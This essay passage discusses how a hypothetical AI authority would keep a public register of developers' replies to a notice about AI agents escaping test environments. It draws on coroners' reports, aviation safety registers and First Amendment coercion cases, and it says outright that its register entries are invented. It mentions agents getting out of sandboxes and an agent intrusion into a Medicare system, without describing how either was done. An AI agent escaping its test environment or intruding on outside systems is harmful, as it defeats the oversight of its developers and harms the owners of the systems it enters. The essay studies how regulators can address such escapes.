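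### The public register

By 3 May the authority's register contains these invented entries:

| Developer | Reply | Authority's assessment | What the authority checked | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Fixed, 12 March | Answers the notice fully | Repeated Alder's test on 20 April; no agent got out | Closed – adequately addressed; next check in October |
| Birch | Not affected, 11 March | Answers the notice fully | Nothing | Closed – not affected, according to Birch |
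| Cedar | Disagrees, 30 March | Gives clear reasons, but tested only an older model | Read the results of the 50 trials | Open – recommendation issued |
| Rowan | None by 31 March or after a reminder | Nothing to assess | Nothing | Open – recommendation issued |

The wording for Alder comes from the ATSB's *Safety issues and actions*, a register that also has labels such as "Closed – Not addressed" and "Monitor". The AI register needs extra labels for developers that aren't affected or haven't answered.

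The authority records each reply separately from its own assessment, as the UK's air accident investigators do, and adds a column for what it has checked. The CERT Coordination Center's page shows why this helps. According to its summary, various affected companies had sent statements and changed their services. But the entries below the summary include a statement from DeepSeek and none from the other six developers, so a reader can't tell which of them had fixed anything.

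The authority assesses only whether a reply answers the notice, because a generous grade for the reply could make a company look safer than it is. The authority describes a fix as working only if it has tested the fix itself.

Testing every claim would take too long, so the authority tests Alder's and accepts Birch's, since it has no evidence against Birch. The result of a successful test can go out of date. In October the authority may find that Alder has reopened the route by building a new test environment from an old template. The authority would then reopen the entry.

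### Should the register name companies that don't reply?

Coroners provide the best evidence on naming organisations that don't reply. Recipients of their reports normally have 56 days to reply, but coroners can't penalise those that don't, as the Chief Coroner's *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report* (2022) explains. In early 2025 the Chief Coroner began to publish the names of organisations that hadn't replied. The first list had 46 organisations, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Coroners seek new approach to encourage compliance* (2025), but the firm knew of at least one that had replied.

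Most recipients answer. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) gives a total of 713 reports for 2024, of which 16 (about 2%) still lacked at least one reply. This doesn't prove that the list works, because recipients also had a legal duty to reply and Clyde & Co gives no comparable figure from before the list began. Some organisations seem not to care, since two replies were about two years overdue.

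The authority decides to name Rowan in its register but first telephones to check that the notice arrived. The entry gives the facts and doesn't accuse Rowan of refusing to cooperate. The Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) states that coroners' offices update their list every six months. An AI developer might replace a model in that time, so the authority updates its register within two working days.

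It also keeps a record of late replies. The Chief Coroner's *Prevention of Future Deaths Report Publication Process Flowchart* (2026) shows that an organisation is removed from the list of those yet to reply once its reply arrives. Removal rewards the organisation for replying, but it also hides the record of any organisation that regularly replies only after being publicly embarrassed.

### When does a notice become a recommendation?

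Cedar's case meets the ATSB's test for a recommendation because the route still exists and the authority isn't satisfied with the monitoring. The authority recommends that Cedar repeat its trials with its newest model.

Rowan's case doesn't fit, because the authority has no evidence that Rowan has the problem. Under the ATSB's test alone, Rowan could avoid a recommendation by staying silent, while Cedar would receive one after explaining itself. The authority therefore uses three rules:

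1. It closes an entry when there is good reason to believe that the developer has fixed the problem or doesn't have it.
2. It recommends a specific action when a known hazard remains and could seriously harm people outside the company.
3. It recommends a test, and asks for the results, when a developer hasn't answered a notice about a hazard that serious.

Cedar and Rowan now have a legal duty to reply within 30 days, instead of the 90 that Australia and the UK allow. This duty needs legislation. Without it, the authority could only ask again, publish the fact that it had received no reply, and tell another body that might have more influence. According to Clyde & Co, coroners can similarly forward a poor reply to a regulator or national body that may find it useful.

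If Cedar refuses again, the authority will close the entry as "Not addressed" and leave both arguments on the register. Any further action would be up to a regulator.

### When does advice become unlawful pressure?

An American authority must be careful about how it tries to persuade developers. Officials can violate the First Amendment by using informal threats to suppress speech, even if they never issue an order.

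The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), began with notices that had no legal force. In the 1950s Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people's morals. The commission wrote to a book wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, at least 35 times about "objectionable" publications. According to the Court's opinion, the notices thanked Silverstein in advance for his cooperation and usually reminded him that the commission could recommend prosecutions. The commission also sent its lists to the police, and Silverstein withdrew the books and usually got a visit from an officer asking what he had done.

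Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice. The Court accepted that Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring the advice, but found that he hadn't complied voluntarily and ruled the system unconstitutional.

Even a politely worded notice could amount to unlawful coercion. In 2018 Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, published letters in which she "encouraged" insurers and banks to review their relationships with the National Rifle Association (NRA) and similar groups. The NRA alleged that she had earlier told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described unlawful coercion. It added that officials may still criticise views they dislike and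 try to persuade others.

Several courts consider four factors: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

The NRA still won no damages from Vullo, because an appeals court ruled in 2025 that she had qualified immunity (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). This doctrine protects officials from paying damages unless the law they broke was already clearly established. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 23 February 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). A future official might find it harder to claim that the law was unclear, and qualified immunity doesn't prevent a court from ordering an authority to stop.

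The invented notice is probably legally safe, because it concerns network security, whereas both Supreme Court cases involved attempts to suppress speech. A notice urging developers to stop their models from expressing certain political opinions would be much riskier. It could also be risky to advise a cloud provider to drop a developer whose published views the government disliked, since Vullo allegedly pressured the NRA's business partners.

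The authority takes some precautions anyway. It doesn't mention penalties in its notices or automatically send copies to a regulator. Addressing the notices to developers in general may also help. A former insurance commissioner quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Financial Regulators See Win in High Court's Narrow NRA Ruling* expected regulators to focus their guidance more on industry conduct than on particular companies.

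These precautions weaken the notice, because seeing a regulator on the list of recipients would remind developers that enforcement could follow. A regulator with legal grounds can still act on a published notice, but it should make that decision separately.

### Why not just telephone the developers?

There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an official could call all of them in an afternoon. One could therefore argue that publishing the notice two weeks later is only for show.

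The objection is largely right about Alder. Alder fixed the problem on 4 March, before the notice was public, and would probably have fixed it after a call too, just as OpenAI fixed a problem with ChatGPT Agent after a private report from CAISI. When the danger is urgent, the authority should call first.

But many smaller companies that the authority doesn't know about may use the same tool. Even when it knows about a company, it may have no contact there. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% provided no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. A published notice can reach companies like these through the trade press or their own customers.

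Businesses that build products on frontier models can use the published notice too. A bank that runs its own agents could check whether they have the same way out. Before signing a contract, it could also ask Rowan why it hadn't replied. If the concern had been raised in a private call instead, the bank wouldn't know to ask.

Publication's most practical benefit to the public is that website owners can search their records for visits by agents. Australia's government learned of the Medicare intrusion only because OpenAI wrote to it. Publication also lets journalists and legislators see which developers have fixed the problem, which disagree and which haven't answered.

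Private calls can also hide improper pressure. In the NRA case, the alleged bargain was made at a closed meeting, and The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) notes that only Lloyd's and the regulator would have known about it. The Supreme Court interpreted the later public letters in light of that meeting. The AI authority should therefore keep a record of its calls, so that a court or parliament can compare what it told developers in private with what it published.

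It would be fair to call the notice theatre if nobody outside the four companies acted on it. To find out whether anyone did, the authority can ask the tool's maker how many users installed the fix before and after publication, and count the website owners who report finding an agent in their records.
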